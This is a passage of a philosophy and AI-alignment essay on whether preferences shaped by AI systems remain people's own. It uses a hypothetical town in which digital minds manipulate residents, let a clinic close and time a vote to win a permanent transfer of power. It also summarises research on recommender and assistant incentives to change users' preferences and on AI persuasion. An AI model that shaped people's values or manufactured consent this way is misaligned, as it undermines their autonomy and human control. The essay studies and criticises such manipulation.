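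The result could also reflect adaptation rather than learning. The former patients are in much the same position as Elster's farm labourer after his return to the countryside. They may have valued life with a colostomy more highly while they had one, and changed their minds once they no longer needed to. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that anybody's view changed. All the former patients must also have had reversible colostomies. If the later study is right that such patients adapt less well, some of them may have disliked the experience all along and remembered it accurately.

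Memory is a problem in other studies too. The Happier Lives Institute describes kidney transplant patients who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 and afterwards reported a rise of about 15. They also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had said it was at the time. The patients had improved, but judging by their memories would overstate the gain.

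### Reading the town's approval in year five

The experiments give no reason to think that adaptation alone could take approval from 40% to 90%. They mostly found modest shifts, and the students never came to rate higher fees above lower ones. If approval in the town rose that far, much of the change would probably come from something else, such as people seeing that the clinics work or no longer having an alternative. But the preference experiments were mostly brief, and nobody in them was trying to produce as much adaptation as possible. Digital minds that chose the conditions for five years might produce considerably more.

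To find out more, residents could record now how satisfied they are and how they rank self-government with a working clinic against the transfer, so that nobody has to rely on memory in year five. They could also withhold the forecast from a randomly chosen half of the adults. If 90% of those who saw it approved and only 82% of the others did (both numbers are invented), seeing the forecast would account for about eight points. In a real town the news would spread, so eight points would probably be an underestimate.

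Satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether the transfer should be permanent. Suppose one district agrees to a permanent transfer while another keeps the right to withdraw, and a year later the first is more content. Given the poster and colostomy studies, we would expect this difference even if the two districts were governed equally well. Residents of the first district may have become more content because they could no longer leave. If asked beforehand, most would probably have wanted to keep the right to withdraw, just as most of the students wanted to be able to change their choice.

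## Why a system that serves preferences may change them

In the town, the digital minds set out to raise approval. But a system could change what people want without any such plan, just because its designers told it to satisfy people. It can satisfy someone by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide, and a system that searches for whatever scores highest may well find the second method.

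In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out when a system that serves preferences would change them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might have been horrified.

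### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it stays fixed.

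Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process is $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of world states, $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which scores the system's taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can alter both.

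If a system can change what a person wants, that person may score the same action differently before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The mathematics then doesn't settle what the system ought to do, so the designer has to choose which of those reward functions should count.

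A cognitive state in the model includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model makes coarser distinctions than Elster does. A resident who has learned that the new clinics work and a neighbour who has got used to them may both count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not generally count as a change of reward, but they use the broad definition because current methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour cannot reliably separate the two.

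Under one definition, a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person in this way. Unintended side effects also count as influence.

This definition gives an odd result for the town's old clinic, which closed because the digital minds declined to save it. If the baseline is doing nothing, letting the clinic close does not count as influence, even though the digital minds did it to win approval. Comparing the town with one whose clinic stayed open gives a more sensible answer, but someone has to choose and justify that baseline.

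### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while leaving him alone keeps or restores his original outlook. The original Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100.

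Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at the time of each step. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, and every later exposure scores +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system exposes Bob every time | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, constant exposure totals $100(H-2)$ and leaving Bob alone totals $10H$, so exposure scores higher when $H$ is at least 3. Ten steps of exposure would score −1,000 by Bob's original preferences, but the system stops using those preferences after the first step.

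Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's high scores as a conspiracy theorist can justify the system in going ahead only if they are comparable with the original Bob's scores. If the original Bob understood how the system added up the scores, he could make his first objection large enough to outweigh everything that came later. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. This shows that the totals mean little without an independent way to compare the two Bobs' scores, though it doesn't prove that adding them up is wrong.

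The same thing can happen whenever a changed person is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases in which the person has only two possible reward functions, chance plays no part, and the change is irreversible. Write $\theta_N$ for the person's original cognitive state and $\theta_I$ for the influenced one. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average reward per step, over an unlimited future, from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$, with the person judging each step at the time. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

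$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_I) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_N} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_N) > \epsilon,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s'$ is the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_N$ contains the policies that never influence the person. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy influences the person.

If the system can score even slightly higher on average with the changed person than it ever could with the original one, making the change will eventually raise its total score. The system loses points once, when it makes the change, and gains the advantage at every step afterwards. If it loses 1,000 points and then gains one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after about 1,000 steps.

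Making the system short-sighted is not a reliable remedy. A recommender that maximises only the next click may choose clickbait, which loses the user's trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 every time. Influence is the best plan only for a system that looks between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

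Another of their examples resembles the closing of the clinic. They adapt the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which a person either puts onions into pots or serves the finished soups on plates. They suppose that doing either task makes the person like it more. Each soup takes three onions, so a person who enjoys handling onions can do the task they enjoy more often. A robot partner that maximises the person's enjoyment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. The person then comes to prefer onions because the robot took the other task away.

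These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of how people's preferences change. The examples show that each kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would occur.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the third column of this table, Bob starts with his original outlook and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

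| Objective | Whose preferences judge the outcome | What happens to Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Exposed | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Exposed | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | The person may get stuck with old preferences, or end up miserable |
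| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | The system cannot aim to improve on that natural course, and may still influence people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Left alone | Little but inaction may remain |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Left alone | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
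| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the set | The designer has to know which set is right |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Left alone | Inaction may be the only permitted policy |

Some current methods resemble rows of this table. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare answers they have just read, which is closer to final reward. This may encourage flattery, since an answer can score well by winning over the person who judges it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward, because it would use the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster.

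Initial reward fails badly for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, though it looks safest for Bob. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, and he is doing nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Initial reward can also trap people. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he recovered.

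The town faces much the same choice. Asking residents now and acting on the answer for good means using initial reward, while waiting until year five means using something close to final reward. Residents who vote now may commit themselves to preferences they would have outgrown, but a vote in year five rewards the digital minds for whatever they did to win it.

### Giving every possible self a veto

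Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without having to define it. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ passes if every reward function the person could reach scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score according to $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The designer picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest.

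Inaction always passes because no self can score it below inaction, and it is the only option that passes for Bob. A single exposure at any step lowers the original Bob's total by 110, because he scores that step at −100 instead of 10, and no gain to the conspiracy theorist can make up for that.

This result seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can seem wrong in a case with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired again. Her scores match Bob's exactly, so ParetoUD forbids the nudge just as it forbids the conspiracy theories. Education and indoctrination could also share this structure, although Carroll and colleagues don't use that example. A bored pupil and a reluctant cult recruit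 may both later be glad of what they were taught. Distinguishing the two cases requires something the scores leave out, such as whether the teaching was true or whether the person was free to leave.

ParetoUD might still allow the digital minds to provide free clinics without any transfer of power, since these would probably suit residents both as they are today and as they would be in year five. But the rule gives a veto to every self a resident could become, including selves the digital minds could produce but never would. If they could make a resident hate free clinics, that possible self could veto the clinics. Taken literally, the rule would therefore place tighter limits on what a system could do for people the more ways it had of changing them.

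Whichever objective the designer picks, the model does not record whether Bob agreed to the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limitation. Their reward functions score what the system does but cannot directly score a move from one reward function to another. Someone who objects to being changed at all, whatever the result, can therefore express this only indirectly. They suspect that no single definition of the best policy exists when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

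### Limits on how much a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, build on this model. They think that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and that designers should set limits on how. They divide preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, and they treat factual beliefs separately. A system may then try to improve people's well-being only within five constraints:

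- It should not set someone's layers of preference against each other, as it might by helping a man earn more for his family until he has no time for them.
- The person should be able to endorse the course of events afterwards.
- The system may move people's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

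The limit on influence is the most precise of these. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance at step $t$ between the preferences we would expect a person to have under the system's policy and those we would expect under a baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran limit both the distance at every step, $\Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$, and its sum over all steps, $\sum_t \Delta(t) \leq B$. The baseline need not be inaction, and they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor.

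The second constraint relies on the person's final preferences, so if a system changed someone thoroughly enough, that person would endorse the change. The cap on influence is partly meant to prevent this, but it compares expected preferences, so a policy equally likely to push someone towards either of two extremes could leave the average unchanged and pass. The cap could also restrict honest persuasion, since a resident who changes her mind after five years of good evidence may move as far as one whom the digital minds have manipulated.

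Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the cap should be and how to measure distance. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Designers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements. This is close to what Nora Ammann calls the problem of legitimate value change.

### How well AI systems persuade people now

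An incentive to change people matters only if a system can change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of that ability in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

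The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | Further points the AI moved people |
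|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims per conversation also persuaded people more, but the number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number. People could barely tell when a partner was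 telling them falsehoods. So even when an AI changes people's minds by giving them information, they may not have learned anything true.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

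The digital minds in the town also have detailed models of individual residents, but it is less clear how much more persuasive this would make them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies of personalised messages conflict. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that tailoring a message to someone's psychological profile made it significantly more persuasive, but Hackenburg and others found only small effects in a 2025 study.

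### Whether the changes last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

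Even the surviving 1.9 points are a change of opinion about a policy, which is much less than a change in values. Kanwal and Tran cite studies of longer exposure to online platforms, including one in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections and became less politically polarised. This suggests that using a system for a long time can affect people in ways one conversation does not, but the evidence is about social networks and political attitudes rather than AI and lasting values. Kanwal and Tran call for tests that track AI's long-term effects on how people evaluate things. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that societies change as new generations replace old ones. If he is right, five years of free services would change the values of the town's children more than those of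 the adults who vote.

By a rough calculation, the measured effects fall short of the town example, where approval rises from 40% to 90%. If all 6,000 residents who oppose the transfer today talked to an AI and 48% of them came to support it, approval would reach about 69%. If those conversions faded as much as the average effect did, only about 14% of them would last, and approval would fall to roughly 44% within a year. This calculation overstates the AI's effect, since some opponents in any group change their minds anyway and self-government probably matters more to people than most of the policies in the experiments.

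It also leaves out two advantages the digital minds would have, which are that they would have five years instead of 14 minutes and would run the clinics as well as talk to people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the practical consequences of AI persuasion to depend partly on how often people talk to these systems, and one follow-up after one conversation is little evidence of what daily contact would do.

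However, the digital minds might not need a lasting change in residents' preferences. They choose the date of the vote, and a permanent transfer requires approval only on that day. If they persuaded enough residents the evening before, the transfer would stand even if most of those residents changed their minds back by the following summer.

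## Whether a shaped preference is still one's own

Some residents might change permanently and be glad of it. Suppose Ruth has sat on the town council for twenty years. She cares a great deal about self-government, and it exhausts her. A digital mind that is fond of her decides that she would be happier if she cared less. Over several months it arranges what she reads, whom she meets and which evenings she has free, until she would rather play the cello in a quartet than sit on any committee. It also leads her to approve of the change whenever she reflects on it. It never lies to her, threatens her or takes anything she was entitled to. She is happier, and she votes for the transfer because she no longer minds who runs the town.

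Whether Ruth's vote has the full force of consent depends partly on whether the preference behind it is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competency, which includes the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means acting on one's own desires and values. Ruth is as competent as she ever was, so the remaining question is whether her preference is authentic. Philosophers developed their tests of authenticity with hypnotists, cults and oppressive families in mind, and the verdicts on Ruth below are mostly inferences from those tests.

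### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own when she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. Theories like this are called structural because they look only at how a person's desires fit together at one time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt offered his theory as an account of free will, and other philosophers adopted it as a model of autonomy.

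Frankfurt's best-known example is the willing addict, who can't resist a drug but is glad to want it. A Pomona College page quotes his claim that a person whose will is the one he wants "cannot claim that his will was forced upon him". By that reasoning, Ruth has no complaint, because she wants her love of music to move her and it does.

The standard objection to Frankfurt's test, known as the problem of manipulation, is that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the approval of it. Ruth would have failed the test halfway through those months, while she was still uneasy about losing interest in the council. She passes once the mind has removed that unease, so by this test she becomes more autonomous as the mind changes her more thoroughly.

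Enoch makes a similar objection using the example of a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who approves of this without reservation. He thinks her approval makes her less autonomous. He also considers a reply on Frankfurt's behalf that if no part of her objects to the preference, there is no self left for it to violate. Enoch finds this depressing, since it would mean that her oppression had completely succeeded, and he would accept it only if no better theory were available.

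Gerald Dworkin added a condition meant to rule out hypnosis. As quoted in Vice's *Personal autonomy* (1999), it requires that nothing influence a person's identification with her desires in ways that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". The condition seems to exclude Ruth, but only if we already know which influences are alien. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and are still clearly not autonomous.

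Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do. Ruth can ask this whenever she likes, but the digital mind has already determined her answer. One could reply that this isn't a real ability, but then the problem is how she came to give that answer, which examining her present desires won't reveal.

### How the desire arose

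On historical theories, whether a preference is authentic depends on how it developed. On John Christman's 1991 test, a preference is authentic if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Ruth's preference fails this test because the councillor she used to be would have fought the change. But the result depends on what she attends to. If the change came in a hundred small steps, she might not have resisted any single step, even though she would have objected to the whole change.

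Christman later asked whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history now. Being alienated from a desire means judging it negatively or feeling negatively about it. A digital mind could satisfy this version more easily, because it could also make Ruth relaxed about having been changed. Defenders of historical theories add that the reflection must also be undistorted. They then need to explain what distorts reflection, and whether approval that somebody else produced counts as distorted.

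Alfred Mele's case of two philosophy professors comes close to answering this. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy more than almost anything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, so their dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Afterwards the two women have the same priorities and are equally happy with them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and that Beth, whose position Ruth shares, isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her mental life.

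Paul Benson objects to Christman with the case of a successful, popular eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look, and who spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and make-up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Benson doubts that she would have resisted these norms about appearance even if she had watched them take hold, because they are so deeply ingrained. Defenders of historical theories reply that the theories' conditions for autonomy are demanding, and that victims of oppression may not meet them if their circumstances effectively prevent reflection.

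That reply is less useful against digital minds, which could leave a particular person's ability to reflect intact and choose changes she wouldn't resist. Ruth would have objected because she had spent twenty years on the council. Her neighbour, who never gave self-government much thought, might pass Christman's test after the same treatment.

Enoch objects more generally that a theorist who lists the influences that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, must still say what they have in common. Enoch also doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without using moral terms.

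### What she wants and where it leaves her

Substantive theories build values into the definition of autonomy. On strong versions, a preference for certain things, such as being a slave, can't be autonomous. Weaker versions require the person to have certain attitudes. The magazine The Philosopher gives the example that she may have to see herself as other people's equal, and cites an influential paper by Natalie Stoljar, who defends the intuition that a preference based on oppressive norms of femininity isn't autonomous.

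Ruth easily passes these tests because wanting to play the cello doesn't show servility or low self-respect, and the norms behind it aren't oppressive. She would fail a strong test if the digital mind had instead made her want to obey it. A mind could therefore satisfy these theories by giving people respectable preferences.

Enoch argues against strong substantive theories by imagining someone who wants something bad until others use unjust means to make him want something good. The new preference still doesn't seem to be fully his. Enoch thinks a choice could also be autonomous even though it is bad for the person making it, such as a woman's choice to go hungry for her husband out of pure love in a society where nobody expects it of women.

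Another common objection is that substantive theories count people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of. Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a weak requirement can be fair if reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept its values. His reply may make the weaker theories defensible as political principles, but it doesn't change the verdict on Ruth.

Rosa Terlazzo instead morally assesses the process by which a preference forms. As Enoch describes it, her account emphasises how valuable a person's options were at the time. Ruth kept her council seat while she discovered the quartet, so she had at least two good options throughout and would probably pass on this description. But the account has difficulty with a shaper who leaves every option open and changes only how much a person wants each one.

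Marina Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's position in the world. People are autonomous when they actually have power and authority over the matters most important to their lives. A medieval serf lacked that power and authority, however contented he was, because his lord controlled his daily life. If a digital mind could change what Ruth wants in March, it could do so again in June, and she could not stop it. She would then lack autonomy even if it never changed her wants again. So would her neighbours, including those it had left alone, because it could change their wants too.

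Oshana's account captures something the other theories miss, but it concerns Ruth's whole life and doesn't settle whether her love of music is her own. It also seems to imply that a nun who freely takes a vow of obedience isn't autonomous. Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in the sense that it favours some ways of living over others. But she thinks other values can outweigh autonomy, so she could deny that the nun is autonomous without condemning convent life.

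Andrea Westlund argues, in her relational theory of autonomy, that an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. If two women both accept a subordinate place in their religion, but only one is willing to take up her critics' arguments, only that woman would be autonomous. Ruth could probably defend her new life well, but the people in the choice-blindness experiments gave their reasons just as readily.

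### Enoch's injustice criterion

Enoch's own proposal is historical and moral. He holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped, in the right way, by an injustice to the person who has it. This is why he distinguishes the fox who can't reach the grapes from the fox whose grapes Aesop took. He presents injustice as one of several sources of reduced autonomy, along with inner conflict and false beliefs, and doesn't claim to define autonomy.

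The words "in the right way" exclude some preferences that would not exist without an injustice. For example, a kidnapper might keep someone for years in a room with little besides a piano, and the prisoner might come to love playing and keep playing after his release. Enoch thinks this preference is the prisoner's own, perhaps because the injustice of his confinement had nothing to do with his liking the piano. Presumably he would have liked it just as much if a long illness had kept him in the same room. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly which causal routes count, and relies on us to recognise the odd ones.

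On this view, autonomy comes in degrees. The more serious the injustice behind a preference, and the more that injustice contributed to it compared with other causes, the less autonomous the preference is. If Ruth had other reasons that were enough on their own to make her tire of politics that year, her preference may still be autonomous. Enoch also considers the objection that, on a broad theory of injustice, hardly anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous. He thinks this would be sad but not implausible, and a reason to criticise society more than the theory.

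People can also make such a preference their own by endorsing it later. Enoch suggests that they may need to understand what was wrong with its origin and accept it anyway, from motives that don't share the problem. The approval that the mind instilled in Ruth doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the mind later tells her everything. If it changed only her view of politics and her feelings about that change, she can still judge the change by the rest of what she cares about, such as her loyalty to her children and her dislike of being managed, and she might honestly conclude that she is glad of it. If it changed all of that too, it is hard to see what an independent judgement could rest on.

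Enoch discusses consent using the would-be composer who came to prefer philosophy. If she lets you take her musical instruments because she has adapted to her lack of talent, you are not a thief. If someone had lied to her about her prospects, or kept her from musical opportunities, her permission might not have its full force. Enoch thinks this is true even if someone other than you told the lie, although you might not know it. The digital minds therefore couldn't make Ruth's vote valid by having one of them change her and another ask for her approval.

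### A shaper that violates no other right

Enoch holds that the injustice that makes a preference less than autonomous can't be that same violation of the person's autonomy. Otherwise the explanation would be circular, because Ruth's preference would fail to be hers because the mind wronged her, and the wrong would be that it gave her a preference that isn't hers. He does allow an earlier violation of autonomy to explain a later loss of it.

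Under patriarchy this limit rarely matters, because there are plenty of other wrongs, such as keeping girls out of school. Ruth's case contains none of these. If the mind violated no other right of hers, Enoch's criterion doesn't rule out her preference, and as far as injustice is concerned it is as autonomous as that of a woman who took up the cello by herself. He doesn't discuss a shaper like this. His criterion isn't meant to be complete, so her preference might still fail to be autonomous for some other reason. The obvious candidates are inner conflict and false belief, but the mind has removed her inner conflict and never caused her to believe anything false.

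The mind's kindness does not clear it of undermining Ruth's autonomy. Enoch says that an injustice may be justified when other considerations outweigh it, but that it still makes the resulting preference less autonomous. So if the mind wronged Ruth at all, her happiness will not restore her autonomy.

Manipulating someone's preferences would wrong them if people have an independent right against manipulation. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, offers a Kantian basis for such a right while discussing how to design AI systems that learn what people want. She imagines refusing a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows it would be good for her overall. A system built to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright argues that even if the system helped her overcome the fear, it would value her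 choice only as a means to her overall good. A system that respected her in Kant's sense would still help her with the fear, but would give priority to her refusal.

On this view, the system wrongs a person by how it treats her ability to decide. This wrong differs from the one Enoch excludes because it can occur even when manipulation fails. If the mind had tried for months to manipulate Ruth and she had remained a devoted councillor, it would still have wronged her, although she would have no new preference to call inauthentic.

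The right not to be manipulated is useful only if we can define manipulation. If we define it as influence that undermines autonomy, the account becomes circular again. If we define it as any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, it covers far too much, since all our preferences may have some causes we are unaware of. Colburn's idea of covert influence is narrower. One could say that a person has a right not to have others deliberately change her preferences by means that would fail if she knew about them.

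The test needs one change for Ruth's case, because the mind has made sure that she won't care when she finds out. The test must be whether the mind's methods would have worked if she had known from the first evening what the reading list was for. They probably wouldn't have, so the mind violated the right. The mind's connection to her indifference to politics is also direct, while the kidnapper's connection to the piano was not. Her love of the cello may be different. If the mind only tricked her into attending one rehearsal and she found that she loved playing, the trick is like the kidnapping, and that love could be her own even though the indifference isn't.

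This repair still permits influence that works on people who know all about it, as many advertisements do. One could object that the mind decided what Ruth would want, and that this decision was hers to make. The objection uses sovereignty (having the last word) to explain why she lost non-alienation (living by her own commitments). Enoch treats these as distinct values, so the explanation isn't obviously circular. But he leaves open whether one reduces to the other, and if it does, the circularity problem returns.

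### Changes that people steer themselves

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change came about, not by whether the new values are good or whether anyone committed an injustice. She proposes that it depends largely on how far the person determined the change themselves, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

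Ammann compares three ways a person might come to love jazz. A man who finds jazz boring suspects he is missing something, and goes to concerts for weeks until he hears what his friend hears in it. A woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. A recommender system keeps showing a third person jazz videos. Ammann regards the first change as largely legitimate and the cult's as largely illegitimate. The recommender falls in between, since it forces nobody to watch but serves a company's financial interests and can encourage compulsive viewing.

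Ruth didn't start her change or know that it was happening, so it belongs near the cult's end of the scale. Ammann can reach this verdict without identifying a separate wrong, which is an advantage over Enoch. But being able to stop a change offers little protection if the change also removes the wish to stop it. The mind could have given Ruth a button that ended its influence at once, after correctly predicting that she would never press it. Ammann offers the account only as a starting point and recognises that self-determination doesn't settle every case.

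Ammann argues that keeping everyone's values exactly as they are, as a cautious digital mind might decide to do, can also wrong people. Extending an argument of Mill's, she points out that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they need room to change their minds. A society that kept its members from pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian even if it never told them what to think.

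The obstruction can be accidental. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how putting a number on something narrows what people notice. Once a school has grades, pupils and teachers attend to what the grades measure and are less likely to notice that they are neglecting curiosity. AI could make this worse. A person reading job applications may realise halfway through that the firm should be looking for something else, but a system that applies the original criteria perfectly will go on rejecting the candidates the firm should be looking for. An assistant that served only the preferences of Ruth the councillor would never have mentioned a quartet. The mind could have told her that a quartet needed a cellist and left her to decide whether to go.

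### Shaping and education

Teachers also set out to change what people want, often without asking, so influence alone can't be the objection to digital minds doing the same. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomy can't require people to create their desires out of nothing, because then nobody would be autonomous. It may require only that they can assess their desires critically, and good education makes them better at this.

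The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Diana Meyers's example of programmes about female genital cutting. One programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but had a different culture. The organisers presumably hoped that fewer women would support the practice. But the exercises developed the women's introspection and imagination, and a woman could complete them and still decide in favour of it.

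The mind might claim to have done the same for Ruth, since every book it gave her could have been honest and worth reading. The difference seems to be why it chose them. A mind that forecasts well enough could pick from a thousand honest lessons the one that would lead each pupil to the conclusion it wanted, and nobody who inspected the lessons would find anything wrong. As with the closing of the clinic, one can ask whether a different forecast would have changed the choice. Someone teaching the history of local government would probably teach it whatever the pupils were going to conclude, but the mind would have given Ruth different books if it had predicted that these wouldn't lead her to the conclusion it wanted.

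Parents fail this test when they teach a small child not to hit people, and hardly anyone objects. But a small child has few settled commitments to override and needs help forming some, whereas Ruth had been forming hers for decades.

Human teachers are bad at predicting what their pupils will conclude from a lesson, and this has protected pupils without anyone planning it. A digital mind that wanted to educate people might have to choose its lessons without consulting its forecasts of what each person would conclude. But it would then be less able to tell when a lesson was about to harm someone.

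## Offers too good to refuse

Digital minds may not need to change what people want. Digital minds that are rich enough can offer people so much of what they already want that hardly anyone would refuse. Someone who accepts such an offer may know exactly what she wants, but one could still object to her consent in four ways. Coercion concerns what will happen to her if she refuses. Undue inducement concerns whether the size of the offer distorts her judgement. Exploitation concerns how the two sides divide the gains, and dependence concerns how free she will be to refuse the next offer. Any one of these objections can apply without the others.

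### Threats and offers

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one person coerces another by telling her that he will make her worse off if she does something, provided that she believes him and doesn't do it, partly for that reason.

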